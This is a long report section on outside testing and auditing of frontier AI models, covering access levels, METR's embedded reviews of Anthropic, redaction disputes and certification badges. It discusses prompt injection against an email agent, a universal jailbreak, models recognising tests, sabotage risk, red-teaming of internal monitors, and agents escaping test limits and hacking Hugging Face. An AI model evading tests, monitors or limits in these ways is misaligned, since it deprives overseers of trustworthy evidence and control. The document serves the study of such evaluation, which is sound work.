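### What outside testing can add

OpenAI distinguishes three forms of outside assessment. In an independent evaluation, outsiders test the model with their own methods. In a methodology review, they examine how OpenAI ran its tests and interpreted the results. In expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their own field and report how useful it was.

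OpenAI used a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its staff retrained the model to find out whether a criminal could bring it to a "High" level of biological or cyber capability, as defined in OpenAI's safety framework. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside evaluators to review its methods and results instead. The evaluators recommended changes over several weeks, and OpenAI adopted some of them in the final retraining process. It recorded which recommendations it had accepted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

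For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI asked biology experts to work through their own scenarios with a version of the model that refuses nothing. The experts scored how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. This can reveal practical help that a multiple-choice test would miss, but a trial with actual novices would be stronger evidence, because the scores are experts' estimates of what a novice could do.

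According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessment is particularly valuable when a model is near or past a threshold for dangerous capabilities, when a safeguard is new, and when testing requires specialist or classified knowledge the developer lacks. For example, if a developer's tests place a model just below a threshold, it would help to have an outside evaluator repeat them. For models far from any threshold, a limited check of the developer's work may be enough.

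Requesting outside tests only when a model seems close to a threshold is a reasonable way to use a small number of qualified evaluators. But the developer's own tests usually determine how close the model seems. If those tests underestimate the model, the developer may never request the outside test that would expose the mistake.

### Levels of access

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't list what that includes. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels. Each includes everything in the level before it:

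| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Send prompts, read replies and reasoning, try versions without safety training, and switch filters on or off | Retrain the model on chosen examples, and see the probabilities of its words and the filters' responses | Read and change the model's internal calculations, and inspect the filters directly |
| Information | The model's standing instructions and tools, an outline of its training data, its safeguards, and statements about internal results | Detailed methods of the internal tests | Full internal reports and transcripts, detailed training data, and rules on staff access |
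| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates or low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or cases where release depends on the result |

Suppose a tester wants to know how often the email agent's model responds to a hidden instruction by writing a particular command to forward the bank's messages. If the true rate is one in a million, a tester with Level 1 access could run the model thousands of times and never see it. At Level 2, the tester could calculate the probability of that exact command from the probabilities of its words. This wouldn't cover other ways of writing the command, but it could reveal a rare danger that sampling would miss. At Level 3, the tester could use the model's internal calculations to search for wording that makes the command more likely.

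Unless a vendor shares details of its internal results, outside evaluators have to take its word for them. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own. Full reports and transcripts would have let METR judge this for itself.

Charnock and colleagues regard Level 1 as the minimum under the EU code and think companies could provide Level 2 now. They found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with full access to its internal calculations. They acknowledge that the code is open to interpretation and that they relied on public information about current practice.

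### Security objections and the replies

Developers worry that giving outside evaluators deeper access will help someone steal or misuse a model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) map these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators and elsewhere. Google supported the project.

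They list seven kinds of risk:

- Someone steals a working copy of the model.
- Someone learns enough about its training to build a similar one.
- Someone alters the model, for instance by adding a hidden backdoor.
- Someone finds a way past its safeguards.
- Someone exposes sensitive information by accident.
- An attacker steals an evaluator's login.
- Access continues after the evaluation ends.

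The RUSI report rates permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous form of access, and sending prompts as one of the least dangerous. Prompting still carries some risk, because a competitor could train its own model on the replies. Access to the model's word probabilities can reveal more, including details of its design.

To reduce these risks, the report recommends that developers keep the weights in secure environments that prevent export, log evaluators' activity, give each evaluator only the access its task needs, and set logins to expire automatically. Developers should also vet evaluators, and contracts should require them to destroy data after use and report dangerous discoveries quickly. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators can use many of the deeper methods through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Especially sensitive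 work could take place on the developer's premises.

These measures answer the objection about stolen weights better than the one about leaked knowledge, because an evaluator who finds a way past a safeguard will remember it after their access ends. But the report's examples give little evidence that professional evaluators have leaked such secrets. Most involve other people, such as a former Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets. The closest case is from 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. None of the arrangements above would require a vendor to hand over its weights.

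Security measures also take staff time, and Charnock and colleagues accept that some companies may lack people with the right experience. They suggest adopting common standards to shorten negotiations and assigning one staff member to coordinate each evaluation.

### How much access evaluators have had

The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 survey covered eight companies. The table adds the length of access for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Charnock and colleagues:

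| Company and model | Outside evaluators | Model access | Longest access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI and Apollo | Early snapshots | Less than a week |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | The nine listed above | A version without filters or safety training | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Filters off | 3 to 5 weeks |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | A version without filters or safety training | More than 5 weeks |
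| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | CAICT | A version without filters or safety training | Not stated |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | – | – |

Most of these details come from the companies themselves. xAI reported the longest access but named no evaluator who could confirm it. Charnock and colleagues, relying on public information, found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days of access.

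The companies also differed in who interpreted the findings. Google DeepMind's outside evaluators chose their own methods, but the company's own staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. Z.ai let evaluators publish their findings without its approval once the model was public.

OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing GPT-5 only after its staff had begun using the model widely. Those tests could therefore inform the decision to sell GPT-5, but not the decision to deploy it inside the company. xAI and Z.ai reported that outsiders finished testing their models before staff began using them widely.

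Some evaluators have since gained deeper access, though not necessarily more time. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI reports that METR and Apollo have been able to read its models' reasoning in evaluations since GPT-5. OpenAI also now gives evaluators specific advice on getting the best performance from its models. But in July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that evaluators sometimes got only days with a model before release, and that several often had to share one interface with a usage cap, so they couldn't run large tests.

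In late 2026, evaluators were still testing final versions in some cases and early snapshots in others, as the results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 showed.

### What three weeks with an early checkpoint can show

Suppose the email vendor gives a laboratory an early checkpoint of its model for three weeks in March and releases the product in May. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can use existing tests and basic attacks to find obvious weaknesses, but they usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build special software or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons.

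If the laboratory gets the checkpoint to forward the bank's messages, it has shown that this version has a weakness, and the vendor has a specific attack to try on the final product. Finding no weakness shows much less, because a skilled attacker may spend months on the product after release.

A usage cap further weakens the evidence from a test in which no attack succeeds. If the laboratory can run the agent 200 times a day, it can complete 3,000 runs in 15 working days. Even if every attack fails and the runs are independent, the result supports only the claim that fewer than about 0.1% of such attacks succeed. Those runs would also use the entire allowance, leaving none for developing better attacks.

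If outside evaluators test a product in March and the vendor releases it in May, the product may change in between. Further training could make the model better at following instructions, including hidden ones. The vendor may replace the filter or give the agent a new tool, such as the ability to open web pages. A dangerous capability found in March will probably remain in the May release, because later training tends to add abilities, but a safeguard that worked in March may not work on the new version.

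Even with more time, outside evaluators might not test the version that is released, because the vendor might keep changing the model during the evaluation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside evaluators sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, which Anthropic tried to reproduce on both the snapshots they had tested and the final version. This helps show whether the findings apply to the released model, but readers have to trust the vendor's own comparison. A few days of outside testing on the final version would be better evidence.

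Outsiders can also test the product after release. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes new models' results on private tests. In November 2026, it reported that a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons, compared with 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Such tests cover models that customers can use, but the results come too late to stop a bad release.

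### Whether companies act on the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies had responded to outside findings. The researchers collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings in stages:

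| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response | 154 (86.0%) |

In the study, a company counted as responding to a finding only if it publicly described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed that measure to the finding. Suppose a laboratory finds that hidden instructions in calendar invitations get past an email vendor's filter. If the vendor fixes the filter but writes only that "external testing helped us improve safety", that would not count as a response.

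Some companies may have fixed problems quietly, or before release under confidentiality agreements, so the 86% is not the share of findings that companies ignored. The sample also includes only published findings. It would miss problems that vendors fixed in private, which makes companies look less responsive than they are, and reports that vendors suppressed, which makes them look more responsive.

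The result is still a serious criticism of vendors that cite outside testing as a reason for trust. Vendors could name a finding and its fix in one sentence of a system card, yet the researchers found adequate responses for only 25 of the 179 significant-risk findings. Governments did little to make up for this. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case.

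Outside advice in the review of gpt-oss led to a documented change, although to a test rather than to a product's safeguards. The case is unusually easy to trace because OpenAI listed the recommendations it accepted and rejected.

When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards on the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that applied the pattern throughout a long task. OpenAI's playbook presents the case as a lesson in how to test safeguards, but doesn't mention a fix.

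Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo warned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. AISI encountered the same problem a year later with Mythos 5.2. Outside evaluators can report this problem, but neither they nor the vendors yet know how to remove it.

### How mature the methods are

The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessment as "relatively nascent". Few organisations can do it well, and without technical standards, evaluators' tests differ so much that the results are hard to compare. Huo reported for NPR in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators despite many questions about the science and the field's independence (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). Krywko finds that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating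 them (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

Evaluators themselves share some of these doubts. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and learn to recognise tests.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a final checkpoint is not enough. One is that models can be aware that they are being tested. Another is that some of the worst harms could occur inside the company long before release, for example if a model sabotages the training of its successor. The third is that many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as its model, such as whether its monitors cover every use.

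Better tests of the model could help with only the first of these three problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems. For instance, an evaluator with only a copy of Claude and its classifiers could not have discovered that Anthropic had left the classifiers off for its contractors.

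## Reviews by evaluators working inside the company

An evaluator working inside Anthropic could have asked which traffic the classifiers covered. Such evaluators can also compare a public report with the internal version and interview the people who wrote it. METR has done much of this work at Anthropic. From October 2025 it reviewed several of the company's risk reports, which are written arguments, with evidence, about how much risk the company's models pose. METR began by reading documents and asking questions, and by autumn 2026 it had staff in Anthropic's offices. But in its latest assessment, it could publish less than half of the evidence it found most informative.

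### October 2025: a pilot report on sabotage

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developers' intentions, contributes substantially to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning its successor's training data. It concludes that the risk from the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 is very low but not fully negligible.

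According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the risk report's argument relies on three claims about Claude Opus 4: it is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes of independent work, it can't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and it is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations.

Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below an autonomy threshold. METR interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist", a questionnaire about assumptions METR expected its judgement to depend on. It then followed up on some of the answers, for instance by asking how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors. It also asked whether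 any employee had blown the whistle over the report. METR published the questions on the checklist but could not publish the answers.

METR agreed that the risk was low. It accepted the claim about complex tasks and mostly accepted the other two. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal almost by instinct, without writing about it in its chain of thought, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. METR considered this unlikely.

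Anthropic revised its report during the review. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems, while the final version listed 3 and 9. The exchange improved the report, but it also meant that METR's published verdict applied to a better argument than Anthropic had first written. In its next two reviews, METR assessed both the original and the revised text, and advised readers to rely on its assessment of the original.

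Anthropic also asked METR to comment on how extensive its redactions were, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. METR found the redactions reasonable. They were small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. They covered topics such as how the company filters training data and how its models differ across generations.

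Only one group of redactions affected METR's assessment of the claims. They covered the increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) used for Opus 4, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. On METR's recommendation, Anthropic told readers what kind of information it had shared with METR, so they knew which part of the argument depended on the redacted figures, though they could not check them.

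### Spring 2026: a sound conclusion from a weak argument

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR read a version of Anthropic's report that included five passages missing from the public one, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed with the conclusion but thought several supporting claims needed more analysis or experiments. It worried that Opus 4.6 had recognised Anthropic's alignment tests. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is useful evidence, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model.

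In May, METR was more critical of another Anthropic report, from February, in which the company argued there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic's evidence included an internal survey about the use of its models. METR considered the survey weak evidence about the risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More broadly, METR objected that AI could speed up research substantially, and so create danger, long before it automated the work completely.

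METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. If Anthropic had advertised that "METR agrees the risk is very low", the claim would have been true but would have hidden METR's judgment of the report's argument.

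According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions for this review. METR also drew on the non-public material from its March review and tried to indicate where this had influenced its conclusions.

### The negotiations reported by Reuters

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies with access similar to employees'. They would publish relevant findings about risks, incidents and internal practices without editorial interference. Later that month, OpenAI also endorsed editorial independence for evaluators but stressed the need to protect confidential information.

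On 13 October, Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had been seeking much more control over audits in private. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) summarises the story, which relied on two people familiar with the negotiations. As of 5 October, both companies still wanted strict editorial restrictions, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators continued until 8 October. Reuters also saw documents showing that some existing contracts barred evaluators from disclosing confidential information without the company's permission.

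Anthropic replied that evaluators it already had a relationship with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. But it acknowledged that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while it is establishing the partnership. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of evaluations. It said that it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose when it has made substantial changes.

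The account relies on anonymous sources and describes bargaining positions, which may differ from the final terms. But Anthropic's reply confirms an important part of it. If a new evaluator publishes a favourable report on Anthropic, readers need to know whether the company approved the text.

The negotiations also covered proposals to have employees monitor the outsiders' work and to ban members of one team from working at competing companies at the same time. Such a ban would help protect trade secrets but could leave fewer people available for each review.

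### METR moves in

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. METR publishes its own results, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings.

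Under these terms, Anthropic can remove evidence from the report, but METR can tell readers whether the company has done so and whether any finding depends significantly on what it removed. METR can still publish its conclusion, whereas a vendor with a veto could have suppressed a critical report completely.

Anthropic also named SecureBio, which had tested GPT-5 for biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. One of Anthropic's criteria for independence is that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates.

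METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free use of their models. It relies on donations and, according to its list of updates, raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR therefore depends on Anthropic for continued access, but not for money.

Deep access also makes an evaluator a more attractive target for thieves. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and attackers later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case.

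### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

On 5 November, METR published its most detailed study of Anthropic so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examines whether the company is improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup is due to AI. If models help to build their successors, each generation could arrive sooner, leaving less time to test it.

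According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the review took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and needed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The evaluators held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic supplied scores for unreleased models and the dates when models became available to most employees. Outsiders usually learn about a model only at launch, by which time staff may have been using it in their research for a while. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and employees' accounts.

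Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that a program or language model can grade. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

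| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about task difficulty. Because most of the other methods fitted the data about equally well, the range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to how much the benchmarks can show. The lower end would mean hardly any acceleration, so METR's estimate of "about twice" relies partly on other evidence, some of which readers can't see.

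METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. On a simple reading, if progress has doubled, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, estimating on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait just as long for the training run, and the experiment may still fail.

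METR also explained how its estimate could be wrong. The models may have improved less at messy tasks that nobody can grade automatically, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models already get nearly everything right. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

### Two versions of the August risk report

During the same weeks, METR reviewed Anthropic's public statements on this subject from August, which said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

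METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. This is only 1.5% below two, and no available method can measure the speed of AI research that precisely. The public wording, "less than two", matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close the estimate was to two and how easily it could be wrong. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

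The difference matters because the vendor chose its own threshold. Suppose the email vendor promises to act if attacks succeed more than 2% of the time. In its tests they succeed 1.97% of the time, and employees acknowledge in an internal memo that the true rate may be higher. If the vendor announces only that the rate is "not yet 2%", customers will probably think there is some margin.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes METR's judgement that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration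 that was occurring".

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this review too. METR says the review describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR could not have made the comparison without access to the private version. But its review appeared almost four months after the date it covered, and Anthropic had released newer models by then.

### What Anthropic removed

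Anthropic redacted METR's own assessment of the speed-up far more extensively, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the withheld material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

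METR found no shortage of data, computing power or anything else that was holding back Anthropic's progress, but outsiders can't examine its evidence. That is a serious loss, because forecasts of fully recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, depend heavily on whether something will slow progress down. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that a naive extrapolation puts such self-improvement less than a year away.

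Anthropic also limited what METR could study. It could refuse individual requests for data, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The check would have produced evidence about how much Anthropic invests in safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the cancellation doesn't suggest that the result was bad.

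METR also disclosed some of its own weaknesses. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The redaction terms were broader than those reported in October. EconoTimes described a power to redact "certain sensitive findings", whereas METR describes a right to redact "any non-public information". Almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so this right lets the company remove practically any evidence. The assessment began two months before the announcement, so an earlier agreement may have governed it. However, METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers which of them relied on redacted evidence.

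According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to keep rivals from using its confidential information to speed up their own work. The concern is plausible, since a study of how a company speeds up its research would be very useful to a competitor. But it applies to nearly all the evidence on this subject, including the evidence readers would need to check the company's claims. METR had endorsed the small redactions of 2025, but this time it reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and warned that readers had to rely on METR's judgement much more than was ideal.

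Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, also accepted this after a committee of the British Parliament asked for the unredacted assessment. White (2026) wrote in a letter dated 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not share the redacted information.

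The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but does not prevent a company from showing it to a committee in confidence. This argument is strong because Anthropic had justified the redactions by the risk of helping competitors. The copy could still leak, but Anthropic had already accepted a similar risk by showing the evidence to METR.

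### Terms at other companies

METR has also worked inside other companies, under different terms. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation of an incident at OpenAI. The House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), from another committee chair, describes how several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face.

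| | Frontier Risk Report | OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The most capable internal models, with their full reasoning, and non-public information about their use and monitoring | Six days on site over three visits, and more than a thousand logs of the agents' actions |
| What the company could remove | Any non-public information about itself | Non-public information |
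| What readers learned about removals | Only those that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions | Any that the investigators considered relevant to their conclusions |
| Verdict | Agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", but not a highly robust one | OpenAI's agents had taken unauthorised actions against Hugging Face's systems |

A rogue deployment is a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents of early 2026 could not have made one robust enough to withstand serious efforts to find and stop it, but expected this to change within months.

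The companies had no right to approve the Frontier Risk Report, and METR regards this as a meaningful improvement on some of its earlier agreements. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. However, each company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information, and METR wrote each participant a private report before that point. A fifth company could therefore have joined, received an alarming private report and left without the public knowing.

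METR is unusually open about how its need for good relations with companies affected the report. It challenged redactions only when they seemed important. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but these choices all favoured the companies. If the report doesn't criticise a company, that is only weak evidence that METR found nothing to criticise.

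In the Hugging Face investigation, the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after hearing OpenAI's comments. They said they had marked every omission of information relevant to their conclusions. A company's comments can correct mistakes, but a change of emphasis can also make a serious finding look minor without removing any facts, and a list of redactions would not show that.

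Inside access has also allowed METR to test protections that customers never see. In March 2026, a METR employee reported finding several new weaknesses during three weeks of attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI had found weaknesses in the monitoring system as it existed up to 21 July. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but that METR has not verified this. OpenAI could provide much better evidence of the fixes by letting the two people who ran the exercise try their attacks again.

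## Certificates, assurance levels and the independence of auditors

METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic and drew on internal records. A company deciding whether to buy the email agent will rarely see anything comparable. The vendor will more likely direct it to a "trust page" with badges, typically SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001, and perhaps AIUC-1. Each badge has an outside body behind it, but these bodies check very different things. A vendor could honestly display both SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 badges even if its agent forwarded the bank's messages to criminals.

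### What the badges cover

SOC 2 is a report defined by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. An accounting firm examines a company's controls, such as who can log in to its servers and how staff respond to incidents. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The company describes its own system and chooses its controls, and the accountant gives an opinion on whether those controls meet the AICPA's criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions.

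Suppose one of the email vendor's controls requires a second engineer to review every change to the filter. The accountant picks 25 changes at random and finds a recorded review for each. This is fairly good evidence that reviews usually happen, although up to 11% of all changes could still lack one, at 95% confidence. But the accountant has not tested the filter against any attacks. The buyer should also read the report itself, because the badge on the trust page would look the same even if the accountant had found serious problems and issued a qualified opinion.

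ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certification body checks that the organisation has such a system and follows it. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate, so the email vendor could meet the standard by recording that 5% of test attacks succeed, assigning someone to watch the problem, and deciding, with reasons, to accept the risk for now.

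AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) that includes technical tests, comes closest to the vendor's claim about prompt injection. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA that pairs AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination and repeats the technical tests every quarter. Most certification is much less frequent, but the vendor could still replace its model the day after a test and sell the new version for almost three months before the next test.

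Brundage and colleagues note that ordinary security audits, including SOC 2, are mature and widely used, while outside checks of AI-specific protections, such as resistance to attacks on the model, are much less developed. A vendor's certificates may therefore reflect only good passwords, backups and staff procedures.

### Reading the scope of a certificate

A certificate applies only to what its scope statement names. The email vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might have this one:

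> The AI management system for the development and operation of the Enterprise edition of the email agent, at the Dublin office, in accordance with the Statement of Applicability, version 3.

A buyer could go through it phrase by phrase:

- **"The AI management system".** The auditor examined how the vendor manages the agent, not how the agent responds to hostile emails.
- **"Development and operation".** If the vendor rents its language model, another company trained it, and that company's work is outside the scope.
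- **"The Enterprise edition".** The free edition may have a weaker filter. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an audit of a company's best-behaved system leads people to overlook a riskier one.
- **"At the Dublin office".** The team that maintains the filter may work elsewhere.
- **"The Statement of Applicability, version 3".** This document lists the standard's controls that the vendor applies and its reasons for leaving out others. The buyer needs to read it to learn what the auditor checked.

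SOC 2 reports have similar boundaries. The accountant may exclude suppliers, such as the company that hosts the servers or provides the model. The report may also list controls that customers must operate themselves, such as human approval of outgoing mail.

An audit's scope can matter more than its quality. A thorough audit limited to Anthropic's commercial products would have missed the human-feedback platforms where its biological classifiers were off for eleven months.

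### The allegations against Delve

A buyer who reads the scope carefully still has to trust that the auditor did the work. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other compliance documents, of faking much of the process. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve was valued at $300 million and that the accuser alleged it used identical audit reports, fabricated evidence and unaccredited overseas firms. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that, according to the accuser, auditors' conclusions were written before the periods they covered had ended. Reports allegedly marked controls as effective without evidence that anyone had reviewed access rights or tested incident response.

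DeepDelver published a leaked spreadsheet and leaked reports in *Delve*, and alleged that the company Delve hosted trust pages listing security measures its clients had never put in place.

Delve denies the accusations. According to IANS Research, it replied that it does not issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the allegedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that in April Delve's founders called the affair a coordinated smear campaign based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its programme, which one founder described as "parting ways". Several clients, including the AI companies Lovable and 11x, announced that they were moving to competitors, according to Inc. These departures don't show that the accusations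 are true, since a client or investor may leave just to protect its reputation.

Delve's point about the auditors would be a strong defence if they had examined the evidence and reached their own conclusions, but its accuser disputes that they did. Similar wording is weak evidence by itself, because many companies face the same criteria and use the same templates. Identical test results for different companies would be much harder to explain.

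Buyers can look up the accounting firm that signed the report and check whether it signed after the end of the period it examined. They can also check whether the descriptions of the tests mention the vendor's actual systems. The email vendor's report, for example, should mention its filter and its mail servers. If the report could describe any software company, the buyer should ask the firm what it examined.

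### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same company can differ greatly in depth, and a badge hides the difference. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. Their rough cost estimates are included here:

| Level | Length and cost | Access | Auditors | What they could miss |
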